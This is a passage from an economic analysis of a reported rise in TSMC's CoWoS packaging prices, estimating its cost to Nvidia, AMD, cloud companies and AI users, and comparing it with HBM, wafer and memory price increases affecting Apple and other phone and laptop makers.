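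A 10–20% rise would add about $10,000–25,000 to the cost of the 72 Rubin chips in each rack, which is at most 0.3% of Morgan Stanley's estimate of the rack's price. The Vera CPUs could add a little more if they also use CoWoS.

### Dearer HBM on the same chips

Each extra dollar per gigabyte of HBM adds $192 to the cost of a B200, or about $240 including memory lost in failed packages. A $1 increase, about 7% on the $15 that Epoch AI assumes, would therefore cost Nvidia roughly as much as a 20% rise in CoWoS prices. The same increase would add $288 to the cost of an MI355X, nearly twice as much as the 20% CoWoS rise.

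HBM prices may rise by far more than a dollar. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4, which Rubin uses, to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein says the lower estimate of $7.8 million for a rack relies on an outdated price of about $16.60 per gigabyte. The difference would add about $10,500 to the cost of a Rubin chip with 288 gigabytes, 30–75 times as much as the CoWoS rise. It would add as much as $15,700 to the cost of each of AMD's next accelerators, which have up to 432 gigabytes.

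Bernstein's $53 is one bank's forecast, and large buyers may have fixed lower prices in long-term contracts. But if the price of HBM4 rose by only about $1.20 per gigabyte, to $17.80, it would add as much to Nvidia's cost for a Rubin chip as the highest estimate of the CoWoS rise.

At $53 per gigabyte, the HBM in a Rubin chip would cost about $15,300, and packaging would fall to about a tenth of the chip's cost or less. The same percentage rise in the CoWoS price would then add the same dollar amount but a smaller percentage to the chip's total cost.

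Reports about Rubin often combine HBM with the memory attached to the CPU, which makes HBM's share hard to see. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* says that memory makes up 62% of the $38,902 cost of a Vera Rubin Superchip, a board with two Rubin chips and one Vera CPU. Most of that memory cost, $19,355, is for the CPU's low-power DRAM. HBM costs $4,943 per Rubin chip, but the memory total includes it for only one of the two chips. If the board's total cost also leaves out the second chip's HBM, adding it would raise memory's share to about 67%. The estimate is unattributed, and its HBM price of about $17 per gigabyte is close to the one that Bernstein considers outdated.

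Nvidia may save money by installing less CPU memory in each rack. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that the company might halve the low-power DRAM in a VR200 rack, partly because suppliers could meet only about 60% of its estimated demand. The brokerage GF Securities estimated that this would cut the memory's cost from about $1.2 million to $586,000 per rack. The saving of about $600,000 is at least 24 times the extra $10,000–25,000 for packaging.

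### A year of CoWoS for Nvidia and AMD

The added cost per chip is small, but Nvidia buys millions of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. The bank KeyBanc forecasts 650,000 in 2026 and 840,000 in 2027, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*. The article calls these "units", but they must be wafers, because its 76% growth figure for 2026 implies about 369,000 in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

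The table below uses the *Commercial Times* price of $10,000 a wafer for the low estimates and Epoch AI's prices for the high ones. The 2027 row for AMD is much less certain than the others because it assumes that AMD's use of CoWoS grows as fast as Nvidia's and that AMD has switched to CoWoS-L.

| Company and year | Wafers | CoWoS spending before the rise | Added by a 10–20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
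| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | $3.8–6.1 billion | $0.4–1.2 billion |
| Nvidia, 2027 | 840,000 | $8.4–14.3 billion | $0.8–2.9 billion |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | $550–660 million | $55–130 million |
| AMD, 2027 | about 123,000 | $1.2–2.1 billion | $120–420 million |

KeyBanc's forecast for 2027 may be too low. If TSMC's capacity climbs steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later, TSMC will package nearly 2 million wafers in 2027. Nvidia has reportedly reserved more than half of that capacity, or about a million wafers. At $17,000 a wafer, a 10–20% rise would cost Nvidia up to $3.4 billion.

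Nvidia's packaging bill will grow even without a price rise because the company is buying more wafers. KeyBanc forecasts an extra 190,000 wafers for 2027, which would cost about $3.2 billion at $17,000 each. That is more than a 20% price rise would add to the whole year's purchases.

Nvidia spends far more on HBM than on CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, so a 10% rise in HBM prices would have cost it about $2.4 billion, twice the highest estimate for a 20% rise in CoWoS prices that year.

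## Who pays: TSMC's customers, cloud companies or AI users

A CoWoS price rise could cost Nvidia up to $3.4 billion in 2027. Nvidia could try to recover that from the cloud companies that buy its chips, and they could try to recover it from AI users. 24/7 Wall St. says either cloud customers could pay more or chip makers' margins could shrink. The most likely result is some of both, with Nvidia absorbing the rise at first and cloud companies paying part of it once Nvidia resets its prices. AI users would hardly notice, because the rise would add about a cent or less to the cost of each hour a chip runs.

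### How much of a cost reaches the price

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a seller adds to its own price. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends principles developed for taxes in competitive markets to markets with one or a few sellers. Those principles also apply to a supplier's price rise because, like a tax, it adds to the cost of each unit.

In a competitive market, the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers is

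1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase their output. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 3, buyers pay 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or three quarters, of a cost increase. If each unit costs $100 more to make, its price rises by $75 and sellers absorb the other $25.

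Nvidia has too few rivals for that formula to fit well. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would lose it more profit on missed sales than it would gain on the remaining ones. When its costs go up, it loses less profit on each missed sale, so it can raise its price a little. With a constant unit cost and a straight-line demand curve, it passes on exactly half of the cost increase.

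Nvidia's B200, for example, costs about $6,400 to make. Suppose demand for it falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $63,600. The most profitable price is then halfway between those two figures, at $35,000. If more expensive packaging adds $220 to the cost, the most profitable price rises by $110.

How much of a cost increase a seller passes on depends on the shape of demand. If a 1% price rise always reduced sales by the same percentage, the most profitable price would be a fixed multiple of cost, and each extra dollar of cost would add more than a dollar to the price. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the shape of its demand curve, and Nvidia may not know either. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected Weyl and Fabinger's formulas for the effects of outside supply entering a market, but the two results above don't depend on those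 formulas.

### When packaging limits the number of chips

Both results assume that sellers can choose how much to produce, but Nvidia mostly can't while CoWoS is in short supply. When supply elasticity is close to zero, the competitive formula gives a pass-through close to zero.

Suppose TSMC can package at most a million of Nvidia's chips, and buyers would take exactly a million at $40,000 each. TSMC then raises its charge by $220 per chip. Nvidia still earns more than $33,000 on each chip, so it still wants to sell all million. Buyers value the chips no more than before, so some would go unsold at $40,220. Nvidia therefore keeps the price at $40,000, and $220 million of profit moves from Nvidia to TSMC.

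This holds for a monopolist as long as it wants to sell more chips than TSMC can package. In the straight-line example, Nvidia's preferred price rises from $35,000 to $35,110, still well below the $40,000 it can charge because of the shortage.

Buyers avoid the packaging charge during the shortage only because the shortage has already raised the price they pay. Once packaging is plentiful, Nvidia can again choose how many chips to make, and it will pass higher packaging costs on to buyers as usual. A price rise that TSMC imposed in 2027 could therefore start to affect chip prices in 2028 or later, if TSMC could still maintain it by then.

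The table shows what could happen to a $220 increase in the cost of a B200.

| Nvidia's situation | Added to the chip's price | Change in Nvidia's profit per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging limits output, and the price is already as high as buyers will bear | $0 | −$220 |
| Monopoly with straight-line demand | $110 | −$110 |
| Nvidia adds exactly what it pays | $220 | $0 |
| Nvidia protects a 75% gross margin | $880 | +$660 |

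The last row follows from the way chip companies set their targets. To keep its gross margin at 75%, a company has to charge buyers $4 more for every extra $1 it pays TSMC. Nvidia could do this only if it had been charging less than buyers were willing to pay.

### Whether Nvidia charges all it could

TSMC seems to charge much less for its packaging than it is worth to customers. Nvidia loses far more money from missing a packaging slot than it would from the reported price rise, and customers ask for more capacity than they need, which makes sense only if TSMC is rationing it. The rise would close a small part of the gap between what TSMC charges and what the packaging is worth.

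Nvidia may also have left itself room to raise prices. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had prompted a revised pricing strategy for the company's 2028 fiscal year, which starts around the start of February 2027. If Nvidia had already been charging the most buyers would pay, higher costs alone wouldn't have allowed it to raise prices. Either it had been charging less than that, or demand has grown and higher costs are a convenient explanation. Nvidia has a good reason to charge less than it could, since its largest customers can design their own chips and are more likely to do so if it charges them too much.

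The revision seems likely to mean higher prices, which would arrive at about the same time as TSMC's reported rise. A cloud company would struggle to tell how much of the increase came from packaging. Most of it would probably come from memory, because higher HBM prices could add far more to the cost of a Rubin chip than higher packaging prices.

Nvidia's sales forecast also implies that customers will pay more per chip. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), Nvidia now expects sales to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, up from 70%. KeyBanc expects Nvidia to use only 29% more CoWoS wafers in 2027. If both forecasts are right, Nvidia's revenue per wafer will rise by about 35%. It would still rise by about 14% if Nvidia used a million wafers instead of the 840,000 KeyBanc expects. Some of that increase will come from faster chips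 and the other equipment in each rack, rather than from higher prices for the same product.

### What the contracts might prevent

Long contracts could delay a rise in packaging prices or spare some customers from it. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in November, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive that month, said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

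Much of that money is for memory. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia's memory commitments had reached $160 billion (*Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). If the $279 billion includes those commitments, memory made up more than half of the total.

Nvidia has reserved CoWoS capacity at TSMC but hasn't published the terms, and an agreement on quantity doesn't necessarily fix the price. If the terms do fix it, the price rise wouldn't apply to that capacity and would fall on AMD and the designers of custom chips. The $3.4 billion estimate for Nvidia would then be far too high.

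C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC's pricing is flexible and varies with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. He was talking about wafers, but TSMC could treat packaging the same way. The reported range of 10–20% may mean that some customers would pay 10% more and others 20%.

A cloud company that has ordered racks from Nvidia at an agreed price won't pay more for them if Nvidia's costs rise later. This is one reason to expect higher costs to reduce Nvidia's profits first.

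### What the margins show

Nvidia has already had to respond to a much larger cost increase. In November 2025 it aimed to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s through the next fiscal year despite more expensive memory and other parts, according to *NVIDIA Corp*, Alpha Spread's summary of that month's earnings call. It managed this for a while, reporting a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026 and 74.8% for the quarter to October, compared with 73.4% a year earlier.

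For the current quarter, however, Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of only 71–72%, on revenue of about $130 billion. That implies production costs will rise 27%, from about $29 billion to $37 billion, while revenue rises 12%. Nvidia is therefore absorbing some of the increase for now. Its new Rubin systems may also be less profitable while production starts up. Even so, its gross profit should grow from about $87 billion to $93 billion because it is selling more.

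The CoWoS rise probably played no part in that forecast, since TSMC had apparently not imposed it by late November. At quarterly revenue of $130 billion, an extra $0.8–3.4 billion a year in costs would lower Nvidia's gross margin by 0.2–0.7 percentage points, much less than the fall of about three points that the company already expects.

A lower gross margin wouldn't prove that Nvidia had absorbed the price rise. If Nvidia passed on exactly $220 on a B200, it would earn the same dollar profit per chip, but its gross margin would still fall from 81.7% to 81.2%, almost as far as if it had absorbed the whole increase. Cloud customers can therefore pay more while margins shrink, although 24/7 Wall St. presents these outcomes as alternatives.

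TSMC's gross margin is lower than Nvidia's, which doesn't fit very well with 24/7 Wall St.'s view that TSMC has all the pricing power. TSMC's margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter, mainly because production of 2-nanometre chips was still ramping up, as 张 reported from its October earnings call. TSMC expects a margin of 65–67% in the fourth quarter.

TSMC has a reason to charge its customers more. Its overseas plants will reduce its gross margin by almost two percentage points this year, and it expects the reduction to grow to three or four points over the next few years. Wei told analysts on the same call that chips were becoming more valuable within the supply chain, which would give TSMC and its customers more chances to capture that value.

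Higher CoWoS prices alone wouldn't offset the extra one or two points of gross margin that TSMC expects to lose overseas. KeyBanc forecasts that Nvidia will use 650,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. If that is right, and Nvidia's share of the total is still the 58.5% that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, TSMC will package about 1.1 million wafers. At $10,000–17,000 each, they would bring in $11–19 billion. Raising those prices by 10–20% would add 0.2–0.7 points to TSMC's gross margin.

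### AMD and the designers of custom chips

AMD has less profit to absorb a price rise. It earned $2.43 billion on revenue of $13.38 billion in the third quarter, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026), which is a net margin of about 18%. Nvidia's net margin was 56% in its latest quarter, and TSMC's was 51%, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. These margins cover whole companies and are calculated after research spending and tax, so they are only a loose guide to what AMD earns on accelerators.

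At its third-quarter rate, AMD would earn about $9.7 billion a year. Its added CoWoS cost in 2027, roughly estimated at $120–420 million, would equal 1.2–4.3% of that. For Nvidia, the share would be 0.3–1.3%. Tax relief would reduce the effect on both companies, and profit growth would reduce it further.

AMD is also a much smaller seller. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports data centre revenue of $8.5 billion, including server CPUs as well as accelerators. That is about a thirteenth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion. Buyers compare AMD's accelerators with Nvidia's, so how much of the extra cost AMD can pass on depends largely on Nvidia's prices. If Nvidia raises them, AMD can add its own $77–154 per chip and remain just as attractive. If Nvidia doesn't, AMD either absorbs the extra cost or gives up some of the discount that wins it orders.

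Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so TSMC's charges may feed into their costs without a separate sale of the finished chip. Packaging makes up about 15% of an accelerator's production cost, so a 10–20% rise in packaging prices would add 1.5–3% to the cost of a typical custom chip. The same rise would equal only 0.3–0.6% of the price of Nvidia's B200, because most of that price is Nvidia's profit.

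Google would therefore see a bigger percentage increase on its own chips than on the ones it buys from Nvidia, if Nvidia passed on no more than its added cost. But the increases would be similar in dollars, and far too small to cancel what Google saves by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. If a firm such as Broadcom helps with the design and buys the chips from TSMC, it could also absorb some of the rise or add its own markup.

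If Nvidia used the rise in packaging prices to justify a much larger price increase of its own, custom chips would become more attractive. That threat probably limits Nvidia's prices more than resistance from customers without their own chips.

### What it adds to an hour of computing

Cloud companies recover the price of a chip over several years, so the useful measure is cost per hour. A chip that lasts five years and is busy 80% of the time works for about 35,000 hours. A $35,000 B200 would therefore cost about $1 per hour of use, excluding the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

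| Added to the chip's price | Added per working hour |
|---|---|
| $110 (B200, half of the highest estimate passed on) | 0.3 cents |
| $220 (B200, all of it passed on) | 0.6 cents |
| $880 (B200, Nvidia protects a 75% gross margin) | 2.5 cents |
| $140–350 (Rubin, all of it passed on) | 0.4–1.0 cents |
| $10,500 (Rubin, Bernstein's HBM forecast, all of it passed on) | 30 cents |

Borrowing at 10% a year would increase each of these figures by about a third. Replacing the chips after three years would increase them by two thirds, because the cloud company would have to recover the same sum over fewer hours. The effect of packaging would still be small in either case. A B200 draws about a kilowatt at full load, so a rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would cost the cloud company more than the whole $220.

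The price of new racks matters far more. Based on Morgan Stanley's estimates of rack prices, the hardware cost over the same five years rises from about $1.60 per chip-hour for the previous generation to $3.10 for Rubin. But Rubin does more work in an hour, so the cost of a given task may rise by less, or even fall.

Cloud companies, like Nvidia, can't necessarily pass these costs on, because while accelerators are scarce, rents depend on what customers will pay for computing time. Rents for older chips are a good test of this, because TSMC has already packaged those chips and can't charge more for them now. If rents for old and new chips rise together, the cause is more likely to be scarcity than the cost of packaging. A cloud company with many older chips would then profit from the shortage, while one that had rented out its new chips at a fixed price for several years would have to absorb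 any increase in their purchase price.

In its latest quarter, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of data centre revenue from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. The largest companies also use accelerators for their own products, such as search and advertising, where they can absorb a small extra cost without raising prices. Firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius mainly rent out computing power, so they have fewer ways to absorb it.

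The price rise would add almost nothing to the cost of a chatbot subscription. Suppose half of a $20 monthly subscription pays for B200s rented at $4 an hour. If every company in the supply chain passed on exactly the $220, the subscription would cost about 2 cents more a month. If Nvidia raised its price by four times that amount to protect its gross margin, the increase would be about 6 cents.

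## How far Apple and other makers of phone and laptop chips are exposed

A higher CoWoS price would not directly raise the cost of an iPhone, because Apple's phone processors use other kinds of packaging. Its Mac chips do too, although the more expensive MacBook Pros use packaging closely related to CoWoS. 许's suggestion that higher packaging prices could make iPhones and MacBooks more expensive therefore depends on indirect effects. Apple is more exposed to the separate rise in wafer prices reported for 2027, which would add roughly $2–6 to the cost of a phone processor.

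### The packaging in iPhones and Macs

| Apple chip | Where it goes | Packaging | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-series before the A20 | iPhones | InFO-PoP | published analysis |
| A20 Pro | iPhone 18 Pro | WMCM | analyst's forecast, leaked images |
| M5 | MacBook Air, entry-level MacBook Pro | conventional single die | product launch coverage |
| M5 Pro | MacBook Pro | SoIC | teardowns |
| M3 Ultra | Mac Studio | InFO-LSI | teardown |

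Apple and Nvidia don't compete for the same packaging lines today, according to *Apple-TSMC*, by the SemiAnalysis analysts Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026). They also state that Apple funded the development of InFO (integrated fan-out) in 2016. InFO embeds the die in moulding compound and runs thin layers of wiring across both, so the connections can spread beyond the die's edges without a separate substrate. The package-on-package (PoP) version puts the DRAM on top of the processor, which keeps the phone thin. Every iPhone used this version when James wrote *Apple R1 Adopts TSMC's Latest Package*.

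The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted by 9to5Mac, forecast that Apple's A20 would switch from InFO to WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module) in the second half of 2026. WMCM joins the processor and its DRAM before TSMC cuts the wafer into separate packages. 3D InCites' *Apple's A20 Chip* (2025) explains that this brings the memory closer to the processor and makes it easier to combine different components. Kuo also expected WMCM to use less material and fewer steps. TrendForce's *Apple Reportedly to Bring WMCM Packaging to A20 Series* (2025) relayed a similar claim from a Chinese tipster, and iClarified's *Leaked iPhone 18 Pro Motherboard Reveals A20 Pro Packaging Redesign* (2026) described images that seem to support it. The images are weaker evidence than a teardown, but if Apple kept InFO, the A20 still wouldn't use CoWoS.

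The standard M5 has a single die, according to MacSales' *Inside the M5 Pro and M5 Max*, so it doesn't need an interposer to connect processor dies. The M5 Pro and M5 Max each connect two dies "using advanced packaging" (Apple, 2026). TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis* identifies the method as a form of SoIC, the bonding technique that TSMC also uses in AMD's accelerators. TSMC joins the metal contacts of the processor and graphics dies directly to those of a silicon interposer, without the tiny solder bumps used in CoWoS. TechInsights considers the result comparable in function to CoWoS-S.

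Counterpoint Research's *Apple M5 Pro Chip Teardown Analysis* (2026) calls the M5 Pro's packaging method SoIC-mH, while TechInsights calls it SoIC-X. Neither calls it CoWoS. The older M3 Ultra joins two M3 Max chips with small silicon connectors inside an InFO package, according to TechInsights' *Apple M3 ULTRA SoC Advanced Packaging Analysis* (2025).

### Apple's server chips

Apple is more likely to use CoWoS in its data centres, though it probably doesn't yet. *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (Charlton, 2026) described pictures of a machine that the leaker labelled "Apple M5 Server". If the pictures are genuine, Apple runs at least some of its AI services on relatives of its Mac chips. *Apple's AI ambitions are outgrowing the Mac* (Li, 2026) reported that Apple was also exploring a server for business customers based on a future M8 Ultra.

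Apple is also developing an AI server chip, code-named Baltra, with Broadcom. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *Apple Commits $30 Billion To Broadcom For The Secretive Baltra ASIC* that the companies' agreement runs to 2031 and also covers radio components. According to TechNode (2026), TSMC is expected to make the chip on a 3-nanometre process, and Apple may mount it on a glass substrate from Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

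Reports differ on how Baltra will be packaged. Morgan Stanley says Apple is reserving more SoIC capacity for Baltra and future Mac chips, according to Saleem's *Apple To Use M5 Pro & M5 Max Architecture*. Baltra could still use CoWoS as well, since AMD uses both methods in one accelerator. GF Securities expects custom chips from Apple and Broadcom to use Intel's EMIB in 2028, according to Wccftech's *Apple’s Server Chip To Use Intel EMIB Packaging Amid Choked TSMC CoWoS*. Baltra should arrive in 2027, so an early version could use CoWoS before a later one moves to EMIB, but none of these reports says that Apple has booked any CoWoS capacity.

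Even if Baltra used CoWoS, the effect on Apple would be tiny. If each chip cost as much to package as Nvidia's B200 and Apple installed 100,000 in a year, a 10–20% price rise would cost Apple $11–22 million. Spread over 200 million iPhones, that is 5–11 cents each.

### Qualcomm, MediaTek, AMD and Nvidia

许 names Qualcomm and MediaTek among TSMC's major customers, but a company can buy many wafers from TSMC without buying CoWoS. Qualcomm's and MediaTek's phone processors normally sit beneath the DRAM, as in older iPhones, and don't use HBM. MediaTek's work on custom AI chips could expose it to the CoWoS price, but that business is separate from its phone chips.

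For consumer products, AMD and Nvidia mostly use simpler packages than CoWoS. Nvidia's GeForce graphics processors sit on an ordinary substrate, with the memory chips around them on the circuit board. Most of AMD's PC processors also use an ordinary substrate. Exceptions include its X3D gaming processors, on which TSMC stacks extra memory using SoIC, according to TechInsights. A price rise limited to CoWoS wouldn't affect the X3D chips, but one that covered all of TSMC's advanced packaging would.

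### How dearer packaging could still reach phones and laptops

Apple's own costs would rise directly if the reported increase covered all of TSMC's advanced packaging, not only CoWoS. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that InFO packaging brought TSMC at least $3.5 billion in 2025, and attribute the growth in that revenue entirely to Apple's phone and Mac chips. A 10–20% price rise would cost Apple about $350–700 million a year. Spread over 200 million iPhones, that would add $1.75–3.50 to the cost of making each one. The increase per iPhone for InFO would be lower because some of the spending is on other devices, though WMCM packaging may be priced differently.

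The M5 Pro would cost more to package than an iPhone chip because it needs an interposer. If the interposer were one full reticle in size, which is probably larger than a laptop chip needs, about 69 would fit on a wafer. At the $12,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a CoWoS-S wafer, each would cost about $174, and a 10–20% price rise would add $17–35. This estimate is rough because SoIC bonding may cost more. The standard M5 in a MacBook Air would avoid this cost.

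TSMC could also raise Apple's packaging prices because Apple and Nvidia increasingly want the same factory space. Apple's InFO lines are mainly at the AP3 plant, while CoWoS is at AP5 and AP6. Kundojjala and colleagues expect the two companies to start competing for space at AP6 and a newer plant, AP7, as Apple adopts the SoIC and WMCM packaging methods. If TSMC could earn more by using that space for CoWoS, it would have a reason to charge Apple more for it.

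So far, TSMC seems to be adding equipment for Apple rather than making it share existing lines. SMM's *TSMC to Set Up Dedicated WMCM Packaging Line for A20 Chip* (2025) relayed a DIGITIMES report that AP7 would have a dedicated line with almost entirely new tools. Wccftech puts the line's capacity at 50,000 "pieces" a month by the end of 2026. These must be wafers, because 50,000 chips a month would supply only 600,000 phones a year. A separate line keeps Nvidia's orders from displacing Apple's, but TSMC still has to find room for it and may need to buy tools for both companies' packaging from some of the same suppliers.

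The iPhone is less exposed to substrate costs because InFO packaging doesn't need a separate substrate. Macs and graphics cards do need substrates, but much smaller or simpler ones than an AI accelerator. A shortage of materials used in both kinds of substrate could raise prices, but the increase would come from the substrate makers, not from TSMC's CoWoS charge.

Higher prices for ordinary packaging would affect other phone chips more directly. A phone contains many small chips for power, radio and sound, and OSATs package most of them. Chen reported that OSATs were already raising prices in July. If packaging and testing these chips costs $10 per phone, an illustrative figure, the 5–20% rise that Morgan Stanley forecast for ASE would add $0.50–2. By late November, however, Taiwanese chip designers had not yet seen a further increase in packaging prices.

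### The wafer price rise for 2027

Reports of a general rise in TSMC's wafer prices first appeared in June 2026. Zafar, in *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge*, relayed a claim by the publication Culpium that TSMC was raising prices on processes going back to 7 nanometres. Uko (2026), in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*, put the increase at 5–10% and said these processes made up 74% of TSMC's wafer business.

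On 21 July, *Nikkei Asia* reported a wider increase, citing several unnamed sources. According to the Reuters summary by Kalia and Shah, negotiations ran from June to July, and the new prices would start at the beginning of 2027. The basic rise would be 5–10%, depending on the customer and product. Older, or "mature", processes of 12, 16 and 28 nanometres would also cost up to 10% more. The reported reasons were the rising costs of materials, equipment and overseas plants.

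Customers would pay a further premium of 10–15% on any high-performance computing (HPC) wafers beyond their original commitments, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). HPC includes AI accelerators and server processors. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, gets "up to 25%" by adding the highest basic rise of 10% to the highest premium of 15%. If TSMC applied the premium to the already higher price, the total rise would be 26.5%.

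Few customers would see their whole bill rise that much. Suppose a company commits to 1,000 wafers and then buys 1,200. If TSMC raises the price of all of them by 10% and adds another 15 percentage points for the last 200, the company's average price rises by 12.5%. The premium also gives customers a reason to commit to more wafers, which would shift some of the risk of a fall in demand from TSMC to them.

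A TSMC spokesperson told Reuters that the company doesn't comment on pricing, but that its pricing strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the figures, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*. The phrase fits the basic rise fairly well, because 5–10% is modest beside recent increases in memory prices and TSMC's costs have gone up. It fits the premium less well, because charging more for extra capacity when capacity is scarce is at least partly opportunistic, even if TSMC also has to reorganise production to supply that capacity.

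Apple's newest phone chips use TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The *Nikkei* report doesn't say whether the price rise covers that process, as Sohail (2026) points out in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*. Two bank forecasts suggest it will. Morgan Stanley expects TSMC's leading-edge wafers to cost 5–10% more in 2027, according to TrendForce, and J.P. Morgan expects a rise of 8–10% for advanced processes. The banks may share some of *Nikkei*'s sources, so their forecasts may not be fully independent confirmation.

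The HPC premium is unlikely to affect iPhone chips because TSMC reports smartphone chips as a separate category, although the Chinese site MyDrivers suggested that the A20 Pro might count as HPC. Mac chips are more exposed because TSMC counts them as HPC, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. But the premium applies only to orders beyond the original commitment, and TSMC has typically known Apple's orders three years in advance. Apple would probably pay the premium only if Macs sold much better than planned.

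### What 5–10% adds to a phone processor

Apple doesn't publish what it pays for a processor, but Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that it spent $9.7 billion on A-series wafers in 2025. Dividing that by 200 million iPhones gives about $49 per chip. This result is approximate because the 200 million is their figure for a typical year between 2014 and 2020, and some A-series chips go into other devices.

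The second estimate starts from the $30,000 price for a 2-nanometre wafer given in Sohail's *Apple To Shift From InFO To Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module Packaging*. If each die is about 100 square millimetres, a typical size for an iPhone processor, about 640 fit on a wafer. If 80% of them work, each working die costs about $59.

| Estimate | Silicon cost of one processor | Added at 5% | Added at 10% |
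|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 spending, spread over 200 million phones | $49 | $2.40 | $4.90 |
| 2-nanometre wafer, 100 mm² die, 80% good | $59 | $2.90 | $5.90 |

A larger die of 120 square millimetres would cost about $71, and the rise would add $3.60–7.10. A standard Mac chip of 160 square millimetres would cost about $96 on the same process, and the rise would add $5–10. These figures exclude packaging and memory.

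MyDrivers gave a higher figure, relayed by TrendForce, of $10–20 per Apple processor, but this includes the cost of moving to the 2-nanometre process. On a $59 chip, a price rise of 5–10% would add only about $3–6, and even the full 25% would add about $15. The two estimates in the table differ by about $10, and a 10% price rise would add about $6, for a total of about $16. The comparison is loose because the estimates use different methods, but it suggests that most of the $10–20 comes from Apple's choice of a newer process, which Apple would pay for even if TSMC didn't raise its prices.

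Other phone makers could pay more than Apple for the same increase. Apple designs its own processors and pays TSMC directly, whereas many Android phone makers buy theirs from Qualcomm or MediaTek. If either supplier raised its prices to maintain a target gross margin of 50%, a $3–6 rise in its costs would become a $6–12 rise for the phone maker. Weak demand may prevent suppliers from raising prices that much. Wei said in July that higher component prices were already hurting consumer products, and TSMC's smartphone revenue had fallen by 4% from the previous quarter.

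The price rise for mature processes would add a little more, because the power and radio chips in a phone often come from older production lines. Each $10 of such chips would cost at most $1 more if they came from TSMC. Other foundries are raising prices too, which TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) attributes to AI demand for power chips and to production cuts at TSMC and Samsung. AI demand can therefore raise the price of ordinary phone chips independently of CoWoS.

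### Apple's room to resist

Across all its products, Apple paid TSMC about $24 billion in 2025, including at least $3.5 billion for InFO. A 5–10% rise on the remaining $20 billion or so would cost it $1–2 billion a year. Apple might negotiate a smaller increase, because the reported rise varies by customer, but it has less bargaining power than it used to. Its share of TSMC's revenue has fallen from a peak of 25% to 20%, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect Nvidia to use more 3-nanometre wafers than Apple by the end of 2027. If Apple orders fewer of those wafers, AI companies may well buy the ones it gives up.

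Moving production elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of redesigning and requalifying Apple's main chips at $2–5 billion, and estimate that for two or three years Apple's products would be worse than they could have been. They consider standard M-series chips a more realistic candidate for Intel's 18A-P process. That option could help Apple negotiate over Mac chips, but would do little for the iPhone in 2027.

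TSMC's wafer price rise is a stronger argument for more expensive iPhones than the CoWoS rise, because it applies to the chips Apple buys. Lovejoy (2026), in *More bad news for Apple pricing as TSMC increases chip costs*, and Chawake (2026), in *iPhone price hike looms as TSMC increases chip costs*, both linked it to Apple's prices three months before the CoWoS report. However, the wafer rise adds $2–6 per phone processor, which Apple could absorb much more easily than the rise in memory costs.

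## How AI data centres push up the price of memory for phones and laptops

AI data centres make phone and laptop memory more expensive mainly because their owners outbid device makers for the output of the same factories. Ordinary DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) now costs about five to seven times as much as it did in the third quarter of 2025. NAND flash also became much more expensive, but its price has started to fall. CoWoS affects memory too, because more packaging capacity lets Nvidia build more accelerators, each of which needs HBM made from wafers that could have been used for phone memory.

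### What a gigabyte of HBM displaces

HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation of HBM, according to remarks by Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, that S&P Global (2026) summarised in June. The figure dates back to at least December 2025. *Micron Q1 FY26*, a guide to the company's filings, says Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave a ratio of 3 to 1 between HBM and DDR5, the DRAM in most new servers and PCs. TrendForce agrees that HBM takes many more wafers but gives no number, so the ratio comes only from Micron.

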